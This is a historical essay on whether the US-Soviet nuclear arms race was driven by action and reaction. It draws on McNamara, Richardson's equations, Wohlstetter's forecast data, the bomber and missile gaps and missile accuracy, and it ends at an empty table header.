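On 18 September 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told news editors in San Francisco why the superpowers kept arming. He argued that a nuclear build-up by one side necessarily triggered a reaction by the other, whatever either side intended, and that even the realistic prospect of one could do so. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". Michael Krepon, who quotes the passage in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), considers it the best definition of the idea.

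If McNamara was right, the security dilemma alone could have kept two governments arming for decades, even if both would have preferred fewer weapons. The arms race could have happened without inventive engineers or greedy manufacturers.

### Missile defence and MIRV

McNamara's example was the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), designed to shoot down incoming warheads. American strategy depended on "assured destruction", his term for the ability to destroy an attacker's society in a second strike. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara said the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert, and estimated that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

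Soviet leaders wanted a similar ability, and a heavy American defence would have taken it away. According to the archive summary of *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967), McNamara expected them to add enough offensive weapons to cancel the American advantage. In private he had estimated that if the United States spent $10 billion on defences and the Soviet Union did nothing, a war that began with an American strike would kill 70 million Soviet people and 15 million Americans. He therefore expected the Soviet Union to add missiles until it could again kill about 80 million Americans, and the United States would then have to expand its defences and its own missile force. He thought this cycle could go on for two decades.

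Similar reasoning led to American MIRVs. The Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow and a second system near Leningrad and across its European territory. In the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected only 16 to 32 launchers around Moscow by 1967 or 1968, and he could not tell whether the other system was meant to stop missiles, bombers or both. The United States wanted MIRVs to get past these defences, but one missile with several warheads can also destroy several enemy silos, which gave the Soviet Union a new reason to fear a first strike.

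George Rathjens of MIT, who had served on defence science panels, took up the argument in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (Scientific American, 1969). He thought curbing the race required reducing uncertainty about the adversary's intentions and capabilities. New weapons take years to build, so planners have to guess what the rival will have by the time theirs are ready. If they guess high to be safe, they build more, and the rival's planners then have a larger force to prepare for. ABM and MIRV made the guessing harder, because satellites could count silos but could not show how well an interceptor would work or how many warheads a missile carried.

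McNamara's own conduct fit awkwardly with his theory. In 1962 he had advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces, "double it and buy it". In his 1967 speech, he explained why missile defences were provocative, then announced that the United States would build a light system against China. The month before, Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, had pointed out that this system would also give American Minuteman missiles significant protection against a Soviet attack. By McNamara's logic, that gave Moscow a reason to react. Halperin (1972), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, called the speech the most puzzling event in the affair and looked to bureaucratic and domestic politics to explain the decision.

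McNamara also offered a different theory in the speech. He said that nuclear weaponry had a "mad momentum" of its own, and that once a weapon worked well, pressure came from many directions to buy far too much of it. This theory is close to the technological imperative, and the pressure it describes would exist even if the rival did nothing.

Soviet leaders did not obviously share McNamara's view of defences. In June 1967, when he explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising, Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive.

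### Richardson's equations

Between the world wars the British mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson had already turned action and reaction into a pair of equations. Let x and y be the amounts that two rival states spend on arms. Then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's spending changes. The coefficient k measures how strongly that state reacts to its rival's arms. The coefficient a measures how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back, which Richardson called fatigue. The constant g is its standing grievance, which makes it arm even against an unarmed rival. A negative g would mean goodwill. In the second equation, l, b and h are the second state's reaction, fatigue and grievance.

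Spending settles down if ab > kl, meaning that the two fatigue coefficients multiplied together exceed the two reaction coefficients multiplied together. To find where it settles, set both rates of change to zero and solve:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

Suppose the two states are identical, with fatigue of 0.5, reaction of 0.4 and grievance of 1. Then ab is 0.25, kl is 0.16, and each state's arms level settles at 0.9/0.09 = 10. At that level, the rival's arms push spending up by 4 and grievance pushes it up by 1, while fatigue pulls it down by 5. If both grievances are halved, each state's arms level settles at 5.

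If the reaction coefficient rises to 0.6 and the grievance returns to 1, the product kl becomes 0.36. Because this is more than 0.25, arming grows without limit. Starting from 10, each state's level of arms passes 44 after ten periods and keeps accelerating. A smaller rise in the reaction coefficient, to 0.45, would only have doubled the resting level to 20.

Once the coefficients and starting levels are fixed, the states in this model have no choice. This is a form of determinism, but the interaction between the states determines the outcome, and technology does not appear in the equations.

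The coefficients are political. A French warhead could destroy an American city just as a Soviet warhead could, yet the United States did not arm against France, so its reaction coefficient for French weapons was close to zero. Fatigue depends on what taxpayers will tolerate and what else they want. Grievance is political by definition, and it matters more than the phrase "action-reaction" suggests. In the stable example, two states that ignored each other's arms would each settle at 2, so reaction multiplies the effect of the grievances by five. Without grievances, both states in that example would eventually disarm.

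### Wohlstetter's numbers

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought that the people who talked about action and reaction had never checked whether it happened. He mainly disputed the belief that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces, built too much in response and so drove the race. *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974), the first of two articles, examined the annual statements in which defence secretaries had forecast Soviet deployments. He found 51 long-range forecasts from 1962 to 1971 that he could compare with what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972. The secretaries gave each forecast as a range.

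| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Midpoint too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the top of the range exceeded the actual number in only 9 of the 51 cases. These figures make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because many of the missiles forecasters "predicted" already existed or were under construction. If one counts only later additions, the Soviet Union added about three times as many ICBMs and twice as many submarine missiles as the midpoint forecast. Wohlstetter's explanation was that Americans who thought a few hundred missiles were enough for deterrence assumed that the Soviets agreed. In 1965 McNamara had seen no indication that Moscow wanted a strategic force as large as America's.

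Wohlstetter, in *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, then argued that the United States hadn't been racing. Its spending on strategic forces, in constant dollars, had fallen from over $19 billion in the peak years around 1960 to $6.77 billion in 1974. The total explosive power of its strategic weapons in 1972 was 40 per cent of the peak. He also used a fairer measure of destructiveness, equivalent megatonnage, which raises each weapon's yield to the power of two-thirds because the area a bomb destroys grows more slowly than its yield. An eight-megaton bomb therefore counts as four one-megaton bombs. By this measure, American destructive power had nearly halved since 1960. Soviet spending had risen steadily over the same period, and Wohlstetter thought that calling this a race stretched the meaning of the word.

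This is strong evidence against a runaway race but weaker evidence against reaction. Wohlstetter treated Richardson's equations as a model of accelerating competition, but they produce runaway growth only when kl is larger than ab. In the stable case, rivals' spending can move in opposite directions. If the example above starts with America at 19 and the Soviet Union at 5, American spending falls and Soviet spending rises until, after three periods, both are between 11 and 12, and then both drift down to 10. Falling American budgets are therefore not enough to refute the model. However, the example does not prove that this is what happened around 1970, and a model that can fit so many patterns is hard to refute.

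Wohlstetter's better objection was to the logic of McNamara's claim that actions "necessarily" trigger reactions. A government that expects a huge enemy force may decide that competing is hopeless. McNamara himself rejected a heavy missile defence of American cities because the Soviet Union had, or could build, enough missiles to defeat it. Underestimating an enemy can also lead a government to spend more. In the 1950s the United States spent enormous sums on air defence partly because planners underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have ICBMs, against which those defences were useless. Wohlstetter wrote that the theory becomes "a portentous tautology" if cuts and cancellations also count as reactions.

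Wohlstetter was equally scornful of the idea that counterforce must lead to unlimited arming. In 1957 a navy study group had calculated that retaliation against Soviet cities needed at most 1,000 megatons, while attacking Soviet strategic forces needed at least 10,000. In its 1960 follow-up, the group warned that the requirement for attacking strategic forces would grow with the enemy's forces. In Richardson's terms, choosing military targets raises the reaction coefficient. In a scenario from a separate 1958 study, the West built half a million missiles. Wohlstetter pointed out that these would have cost more than America's national product, and that governments stop long before that. Fatigue presumably rises steeply as the bill grows, and Richardson's simple equations leave this out. America kept aiming at military targets while its strategic budget shrank.

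Wohlstetter also borrowed an argument from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had suggested in 1958 that new technology could restrain an arms race. A government that can answer a threat with a better weapon may not need more weapons, whereas a ban on improvements might push it to build more of the ones it has. This argument conflicts with the usual version of the technological imperative, and it fits the American record up to 1972 fairly well.

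### The critics reply

Morton Halperin, who had served in McNamara's Pentagon, and Jeremy Stone accused Wohlstetter of attacking a straw man. They wrote that hardly anyone believed in "invariable" overestimation, and that his only quotation containing the word had no citation. The closest sentence they could find, in Herbert York's *Race to Oblivion*, did not contain the word.

Their more important reply was that Wohlstetter had counted the wrong things. American officials had underestimated the number of Soviet missiles but overestimated Soviet missile defences, Soviet MIRVs and Chinese ICBMs, and they used those overestimates to justify American MIRVs and ABMs. In 1967 McNamara told Congress to plan on the assumption that the Soviet Union would have some sort of ABM system around its major cities by the early 1970s. Moscow was the only city where it ever deployed one. Halperin and Stone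 added that Congress does not act on secret forecasts. Officials can release the alarming parts and keep the rest classified, so a small threat can still produce a large response.

Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who was far more hawkish, recalled that the United States had once expected the Soviets to have some 2,000 long-range interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 they had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones with a clear role against missiles. Nitze thought the estimates had been reasonable, because the Soviets had tested one system against both aircraft and missiles. He believed they gave up its missile role when they saw that American MIRVs would overwhelm it. If so, the American reaction to the expected interceptors helped make the forecast wrong.

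George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's former science adviser, did not accept that excuse. In The New York Review of Books in 1979, he described a series of false alarms. The Americans planned multiple warheads in response to a defence site near Leningrad, which the Soviets then abandoned. Work on the Moscow system had slowed by 1967. American attention moved to a large network called Tallinn, which the CIA gradually concluded could shoot down only aircraft. The Pentagon still deployed the first MIRVs in 1970, arguing that it needed them to get through Soviet defences.

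The MIRV programme did not slow down as the threat from Soviet defences faded. This suggests that it was not purely a reaction to those defences and that something inside the United States was also keeping it going.

Kistiakowsky was less convincing when he claimed that Soviet forces had hardly ever exceeded the American worst case. By Wohlstetter's count, they had exceeded the high forecast 42 times out of 51. Kistiakowsky himself conceded that American intelligence had badly underestimated Soviet silo-building, which ran at more than 250 silos a year from 1967 to 1969. But he also noted that American strategic warheads had more than doubled since 1970. Wohlstetter's series ended in 1972, too early to show most of this increase. His warhead total also included air-defence warheads, whose rapid decline hid a rise of about half in offensive warheads since the late 1950s.

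Wohlstetter had warned against replacing underestimates with overestimates, and something like that happened. Pavel Podvig reports in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) that some intelligence projections of Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s were as high as 14,000. The actual number was less than half that.

The best-remembered reply came from Paul C. Warnke, another former Pentagon official, whose 1975 article "Apes on a Treadmill" did not dispute the figures. His grandson explains in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019) that Warnke thought the whole pursuit of nuclear advantage was pointless. He proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programmes and take further steps if Moscow froze its own build-up. This would have tested the action-reaction theory, which implies that restraint by one side should produce restraint by the other.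 Harold Brown, the defence secretary under President Carter and a supporter of arms control, later doubted it would have worked, observing that the Soviets built up whether America built up or slowed down.

### Looking for reaction in the budgets

Political scientists have used statistics to test whether rivals react to each other's arms spending. A common test is whether a rival's past spending helps predict a state's current spending, after accounting for the state's own past spending. In 1981, Stephen Majeski and David Jones applied such tests to a number of rivalries and found no sign of interaction in most. Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980), in *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, likewise doubted that the superpowers' nuclear build-ups were driving each other.

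John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued in 1988 that researchers had been looking for the wrong pattern. A government with a large intelligence service forecasts its rival's spending and adjusts at once, rather than waiting for the rival's budget and responding a year later. A well-informed reaction therefore shows little or none of the delay that the usual test looks for. They modelled American and Soviet spending on the assumption that each side made the best forecast it could, and found the data consistent with that assumption.

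The absence of a delayed response could mean that the superpowers ignored each other or that they anticipated each other very well. Budget changes in the same year don't show which is true either, since a crisis such as the Korean War could raise both budgets at once.

The data are also poor. There are only a few dozen annual figures, and the Soviet ones are Western estimates of a secret budget. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the rouble cost of Soviet defence. Even accurate totals would miss much of what McNamara described, because a government can replace single warheads with MIRVs without changing its total military budget much.

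The British-American strategist Colin Gray (1982) offered an explanation for these mixed results in *Understanding the Arms Race*. He argued that action and reaction worked at two levels. A large shift in total American defence spending, as in the Korean War, would eventually affect Soviet spending, and Soviet forces would find tactical answers to particular American weapons. But each country's own institutions and strategic habits mostly shaped its decisions about major programmes, and the Soviet defence industry followed five-year plans that did not allow quick responses.

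Gray's best example was Safeguard, the ABM system that President Nixon proposed in 1969 to protect American missile silos. Opponents predicted that the Soviet Union would respond with forces able to defeat it. The Soviet Union did deploy such forces, although the ABM Treaty of 1972 had effectively stopped Safeguard. In Gray's view, the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy American missiles with or without an American defence, so they would have built much the same force either way. A weapon's ability to defeat a rival's system therefore doesn't prove that a country built it in response to that system.

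### The later conservative case

In 2021 the National Institute for Public Policy, a conservative think tank, published *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, by Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne. They objected mainly to a political argument. For fifty years, critics of new American weapons had warned that each one would set off an arms race, and had argued that American restraint would bring Soviet or Russian restraint. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne found that these predictions had failed in every case they examined. More than a dozen former senior officials from both parties agreed in interviews that the public debate had misused the action-reaction idea.

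Payne (2021), speaking at the study's launch, gave the ABM Treaty as an example. Its supporters had expected that limiting defences would leave the Soviet Union no reason to keep adding missiles. Instead, the Soviet Union deployed a new generation of MIRVed ICBMs, and by the mid-1970s it was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, according to Podvig's figures. General Nikolai Detinov, who took part in Soviet arms control policy, later explained that the treaty had freed resources for those missiles. At the same event, David Trachtenberg cited the Strategic Defense Initiative, among other examples. Critics had warned that it would accelerate the offensive race and wreck arms control, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty followed in 1987.

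American restraint on missile defence plainly did not stop the Soviet build-up, which is good evidence that restraint by one side does not automatically produce restraint by the other. But the Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973, so their development must have begun before the ABM Treaty, while the United States was already deploying its own. The treaty may have helped pay for the Soviet programme without causing it. The Strategic Defense Initiative is a weak test of whether each side reacted to the other, because it never produced a working shield that Moscow had to overcome.

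Trachtenberg also cited America's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, which coincided with a new treaty reducing offensive weapons. But reactions can take years. In 2018 President Putin presented new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as a response to the withdrawal. He may have been justifying weapons that Russia wanted anyway, the same difficulty Gray found with Safeguard.

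The conservative argument also contains a tension. Payne maintained that American programmes since the 1960s had been reactions to the armaments and aggressive policies of America's opponents. If so, reaction was an important cause of at least the American half of the race. Payne and his colleagues are in effect denying that the United States started the race, and that dispute is more about blame than about what drove the race.

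### Where reaction is easiest to see

Even Wohlstetter accepted that the superpowers influenced each other's choice of weapons. He thought the United States shifted from bombs dropped over their targets to missiles mainly because Soviet air defences had grown. That shift reduced the total explosive power of the American force, so a country can react to a rival by buying different weapons and end up with a less destructive force. Krepon regards action-reaction as a staple of the competition and sees it most clearly in the missile defences and MIRVs of the late 1960s and early 1970s, and in the new intermediate-range missiles of a decade later.

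The intermediate-range missiles are probably the clearest case, because NATO said openly that it was reacting. The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of western Europe, in the second half of the 1970s. In December 1979 the NATO governments decided to station new American missiles in Europe in reply, and also offered to negotiate. In 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its own missiles. Moscow refused, and the American missiles began to arrive in 1983. Four years later the two governments agreed to destroy both sets of missiles, so they were able to negotiate and reverse a reaction that McNamara's theory would have predicted.

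## Were the rivals right to think they were in a race?

A government can only react to what it believes about its rival, which may be wrong. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who studies existential risk, argued in 2022 that the United States twice rushed to build a weapon in the mistaken belief that a rival was rushing too. American scientists pushed for the atomic bomb because they thought Germany was building one. After 1957, American analysts pushed for ICBMs because they thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds. Belfield treats the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s as another, smaller case. He thinks the main effect of these mistakes was that the United States brought dangerous weapons forward on its own, the bomb by perhaps a decade and ICBMs by about five years.

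If he is right, much of the timing of the arms race depended on bad intelligence, which physics did not make inevitable. Historians and declassified estimates mostly support his account of what the rivals were doing, but they give less support to his estimates of how much the mistakes mattered.

### The German bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the atomic research at the University of Chicago, wrote to warn Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime science, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had seen no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues and might have started sooner. The warning also helped his case for speeding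 up the American project.

Compton was right about what the Germans knew. The historian Mark Walker judges that the two countries had achieved similar results up to that summer, and Werner Heisenberg had told German leaders that uranium-235 and plutonium would make explosives of unimaginable power. But Army Ordnance had already decided that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and had handed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942 Heisenberg told a military delegation that he had doubts about a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. The research continued at laboratory scale. Germany instead spent on rockets at the scale of the Manhattan Project, as PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* explains. When the war ended, German physicists had not separated the uranium isotopes or got a reactor working.

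The American and German governments had much the same science but made opposite decisions about the bomb at about the same time. The Americans thought they could finish one before the war ended, while the Germans thought that they could not and that anyone else was very unlikely to. Fear of a rival helped to keep the German project going but did not turn it into a race. Heisenberg cited the probable American programme when he argued for continued funding, and Walker thinks Heisenberg visited Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in 1941 hoping to learn how far the Americans had got.

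The Allies discovered their mistake gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress, partly because British agents could account for Heisenberg's movements so easily. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while any definite possibility of a German bomb remained. In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that America was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was speaking of the race in the past tense. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies to inspect German laboratories, reported that there was no German bomb. According to Wellerstein, Groves seems not to have been fully convinced until spring 1945. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos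 once the danger had passed.

Belfield is therefore right that the Americans were racing alone from about the middle of 1942. Before then, their fear was reasonable.

Belfield's estimate that the bomb came a decade early assumes that the scientists never persuaded Washington to launch a crash programme. France offers a rough guide to how long a less hurried programme would take. It decided in 1952 to build reactors suited to making plutonium and tested a bomb in 1960, though it already knew that a bomb would work. An American project that began in 1946 and moved at the French pace would have finished around 1954, close to Belfield's date. But the Cold War would soon have given Washington a new reason to hurry. The Manhattan Project took about three years to go from the decision to begin production to a test, so a crash programme launched during the Berlin crisis of 1948 might have succeeded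 by 1951. Britain also had its own project, which it set aside only in order to join the American one. A delay of five to ten years seems plausible.

Better intelligence alone would have achieved much less. Germany was only completing its decision in June 1942, so no spy could have told Washington about it long before then. The first good evidence came at the end of 1943, when the Americans were already building their factories. They later used the bomb against Japan, which they had never feared would build one.

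### The bomber gap

In July 1955 American air attachés watched 28 Bison long-range bombers fly over Moscow in three groups. Air Force analysts inferred that the Soviet Union had about twice as many. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says the display was a trick in which the same ten or so aircraft flew past more than once, though the journalist Fred Kaplan notes that nobody has confirmed this.

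In March 1956, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 400 Bison and 300 Bear heavy bombers by mid-1959. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all and kept about 100 Bears in long-range service. The agencies had admitted that their evidence was fragmentary and that they were relying partly on what they thought Soviet leaders would decide they needed.

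In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Kaplan describes how the forecast was discredited. The Air Force had estimated the floor space of the Moscow factory, assumed that it ran two shifts and would grow more efficient, and expected a second factory to open. The forecast would hold only if the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. CIA economists who studied photographs of the tail numbers found some ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, which halved the estimated output. In July 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed nine bomber bases, and the photographs showed no Bisons.

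It is hard to say how many American bombers the scare produced. Belfield points to a fleet of more than 2,500, but America had begun deploying its main medium bomber, the B-47, before the 1955 display. The U-2 photographs also helped the White House refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s, so better information slowed the build-up somewhat.

### The missile gap

According to Kaplan, analysts carried their forecast for Soviet bombers over to missiles. They had expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. In November 1957, a few weeks after Sputnik, they forecast 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if Moscow rushed. They had no solid evidence for the number. In a February 1959 paper, CIA analysts explained that they had arbitrarily picked forces of 100 and 500 missiles as yardsticks because they lacked evidence of Soviet intentions.

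In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, Parkinson and Potter (1975) compare the agencies' February 1960 forecast with the launcher count that later analysis established.

| Date | Actual Soviet ICBM launchers | Forecast by most agencies | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

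In mid-1961 the United States had about forty ICBMs, ten times as many as the Soviet Union. But in a June 1961 estimate, US intelligence agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. The Air Force said at least 120, and only the Army and Navy said "a few". The sharp revision came on 21 September, in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which gives a range of 10 to 25. Belfield, following the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, instead writes that the June estimate revealed the American lead.

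Ellsberg thought that a government bent on world conquest would have built far more missiles while it had the chance, so he concluded that American assumptions about Soviet aims had been wrong. The September estimate suggests a more technical reason for the small number. The first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and burned a super-cold fuel that crews could not keep in the missile for long. Around 1958, Soviet leaders seem to have decided to deploy only a few and speed up work on a smaller successor. American analysts still believed that Moscow wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practical.

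They also counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of which could reach NATO countries in Europe. West Germans therefore faced a real Soviet missile build-up. Belfield's description of a race run alone fits intercontinental missiles from about 1958 to 1961, but it fits other missiles and other years less well.

### Did the scare bring ICBMs forward by five years?

The United States began serious work on an ICBM in 1954, and President Eisenhower gave it the highest national priority in September 1955, two years before Sputnik. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) points out that the public did not know how much work was already under way. The first American ICBM unit entered service in 1959, too soon for the missile to have originated in a scare that began in late 1957. The scare did not create the Soviet ICBM either, because that missile had already flown.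 Fear of Soviet rockets did influence the American decisions of 1954 and 1955, but that fear was well founded, since the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM and tested it before the United States tested its own.

The missile gap could still have affected how many missiles America built and how quickly. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. A rough measure of the effect is how far behind its actual schedule the United States would have been if it had only matched the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union reached 38 launchers in mid-1962, about a year after the United States reached 40, so the lag would have been about a year at that point and longer later, as American production grew. That is a real difference in pace, but Belfield's five years looks too long for the arrival of the weapon.

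### Why the estimates were wrong

Soviet secrecy hid weakness as well as strength, and Nikita Khrushchev took advantage of it. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. According to Parkinson and Potter, CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and America, told them that the programme was a bluff and barely existed.

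American secrecy did harm too. Eisenhower had seen the U-2 photographs and distrusted talk of a gap, but he would not reveal the flights to the senators who accused him of complacency. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the national estimates to contractors, including RAND, the Air Force's research institute. RAND's strategists then relied on Air Force figures and thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles. They did not know that other agencies expected as few as 50.

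It was also hard to prove that a threat did not exist. Groves faced this problem in 1944, and the missile analysts faced it again. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a large deployment would need up to 500,000 construction workers, yet nobody had seen signs of them. The Air Force answered that the evidence must be somewhere the Americans had not looked. Planners have a reason to assume the worst, because they risk losing a war if they miss a real missile force but only waste money if they prepare for an imaginary one.

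The organisations that wanted missiles also tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. Kaplan writes that in 1958 Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made America's Atlas ICBM, heard that the Soviet Union had tested only six ICBMs. His company reckoned that a missile needed at least twenty tests, so six tests were inconsistent with the forecast that the Soviets would have 100 operational ICBMs by 1959 or 1960. Lanphier was right about the inconsistency, but he concluded that the CIA had miscounted the tests, when it was the forecast that was wrong. He took his complaint to Senator Stuart Symington, who took it to Eisenhower.

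The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and their forecasts were the lowest. But self-interest cannot explain all the forecasts. The CIA had no missiles to buy, and in 1960 it still expected 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, according to its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Its analysts shared the Air Force's belief that Moscow wanted a large force as soon as possible.

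### What satellites changed

The first successful American spy satellite, launched in August 1960 under a programme called Corona, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. With such wide coverage, failing to find missiles became evidence that there were few. If the Soviet Union had built 20 launch complexes with eight launchers each, it would have had roughly the force that most agencies had forecast for mid-1961. With those complexes scattered at random over the likely areas, a search of one-tenth of the areas would miss every complex about one time in eight, and a search of half would miss them all about once in a million.

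By September 1961 the agencies thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain launch complexes, and they had found only five confirmed or possible ones. Penkovsky's reports also suggested that there were few launchers. The agencies predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

Satellites were much better at finding launchers than at revealing what a government would decide to build later. Wohlstetter showed that American forecasts of Soviet missiles were too low for most of the following decade, even though satellites were photographing the silos.

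### Errors in the other direction

The most famous underestimate came before satellites existed. The CIA had thought the first Soviet atomic test would most probably come in mid-1953, but it took place in August 1949. Keith Brewer, whom Kaplan describes as the head of naval intelligence, had worked on the Manhattan Project at Oak Ridge and, even after the test, could not accept that the Soviet Union had matched that work. For years afterwards, the Navy estimated that the Soviets had about a fifth as much bomb material as other agencies thought. This made people distrust the Navy's low missile forecasts, which turned out to be the most accurate.

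Underestimates can also speed up a race once they are discovered. After the Soviet test in 1949, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. The resulting paper, NSC 68, warned that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a surprise nuclear attack within four or five years, and called for a rapid build-up. Holloway notes that the build-up looked unrealistic until the Korean War began in June 1950. If American officials had known in 1947 how well the Soviet project was going, they might have started arming sooner. This counts against the idea that governments raced only because they exaggerated the threat, though it supports the broader point that they were reacting to beliefs.

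### Could better information have changed the pace?

Eisenhower's record is the best evidence that better information could lead to restraint. He had better information than his critics, and he resisted both the bomber scare and the missile scare. But he also worried about the cost of defence, so he might have resisted them even without that information.

President Kennedy, however, knew by the autumn of 1961 that the United States was ahead, and the build-up still continued under him and President Johnson until the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in 1967. By the time the supposed missile gap was disproved, the missile programmes already had contractors, bases and supporters in Congress. The Manhattan Project had likewise continued after its original purpose disappeared. Good information seems to restrain a build-up most when it arrives before a government has committed itself.

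Telling a rival what you know can also do harm. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, made clear in a speech that America knew it was ahead. The largest nuclear test in history followed nine days later. Khrushchev had announced it before Gilpatric spoke, which counts against Belfield's suggestion that the speech provoked it by humiliating him. The speech is more plausibly linked to the Cuban missile crisis. Holloway thinks Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 mainly to strengthen his strategic position, and after the speech he could no longer do that by bluffing.

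These episodes count against strict determinism about the pace of the race, because some of the beliefs that drove it could easily have been different. Corona succeeded only on its fourteenth attempt. If the first flight to carry a camera, in June 1959, had worked, American analysts could have had satellite photographs more than a year sooner, and the claim of a missile gap might have been discredited before Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The United States would still have had ICBMs, because it had been developing them since 1954, but Kennedy would have had less reason to promise more of them.

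## How far did laboratories and armed services decide what was built?

Washington could use estimates of Soviet forces to help decide how many missiles to buy, but people still had to decide what the missiles should be good at. In 1959 American long-range missiles typically landed a mile or more from their targets, and by 1990 they typically landed within about a hundred metres. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed guidance engineers, military officers and former defence secretaries. He concluded that this improvement was not an inevitable result of technical progress, and that particular laboratories and branches of the armed services had pursued it, sometimes against resistance from others.

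Accuracy is a hard test for this argument because it improved every few years, which is about as close as weapons history comes to a technology developing independently of people's choices.

### Steering without an outside signal

*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) explains that an ICBM's main engines burn for only the first three to five minutes of a half-hour flight. A smaller rocket then makes the last corrections and releases the warheads, which fall with no power or guidance. If a warhead is travelling a tenth of a metre per second too fast when released, the error grows to at least 150 metres over the remaining 25 minutes.

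Missiles of this kind steer by inertial guidance. Gyroscopes measure the missile's rotation and accelerometers measure its acceleration. A computer adds up the accelerations to get the missile's speed, then uses the speed to work out its position. A passenger in a windowless train could in principle track the train's position in the same way, by noting every push and bend. The system needs no radio beam or landmark, so an enemy cannot jam it.

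Gravity is the main complication in inertial navigation, because an accelerometer in free fall reads zero even as it speeds towards the ground. Engineers therefore have to load the computer with a mathematical model of the Earth's gravity. In the 1940s the physicist George Gamow thought such problems made accurate inertial navigation impossible, and its supporters had to win over sceptics before they could get money to build it.

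Missile accuracy matters very little when the target is a city, but a great deal when it is a silo. Bunn and Tsipis calculate that a half-megaton warhead would have to explode within about 300 metres of a Minuteman silo to destroy the missile inside. A similar explosion would wreck most houses five kilometres away, so missing by a kilometre would do little to spare a city.

The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²), where R is the greatest distance at which the explosion destroys the silo, and CEP is the distance from the target within which half the warheads land. If R equals the CEP, the chance is one half. For a Soviet warhead with a CEP of 250 metres, the formula gives 63 per cent, the same figure that Bunn and Tsipis give. The table applies the formula to American missiles, assuming that each carried the same half-megaton warhead and worked perfectly.

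| Missile | In service from | CEP | Chance of destroying a silo with one warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
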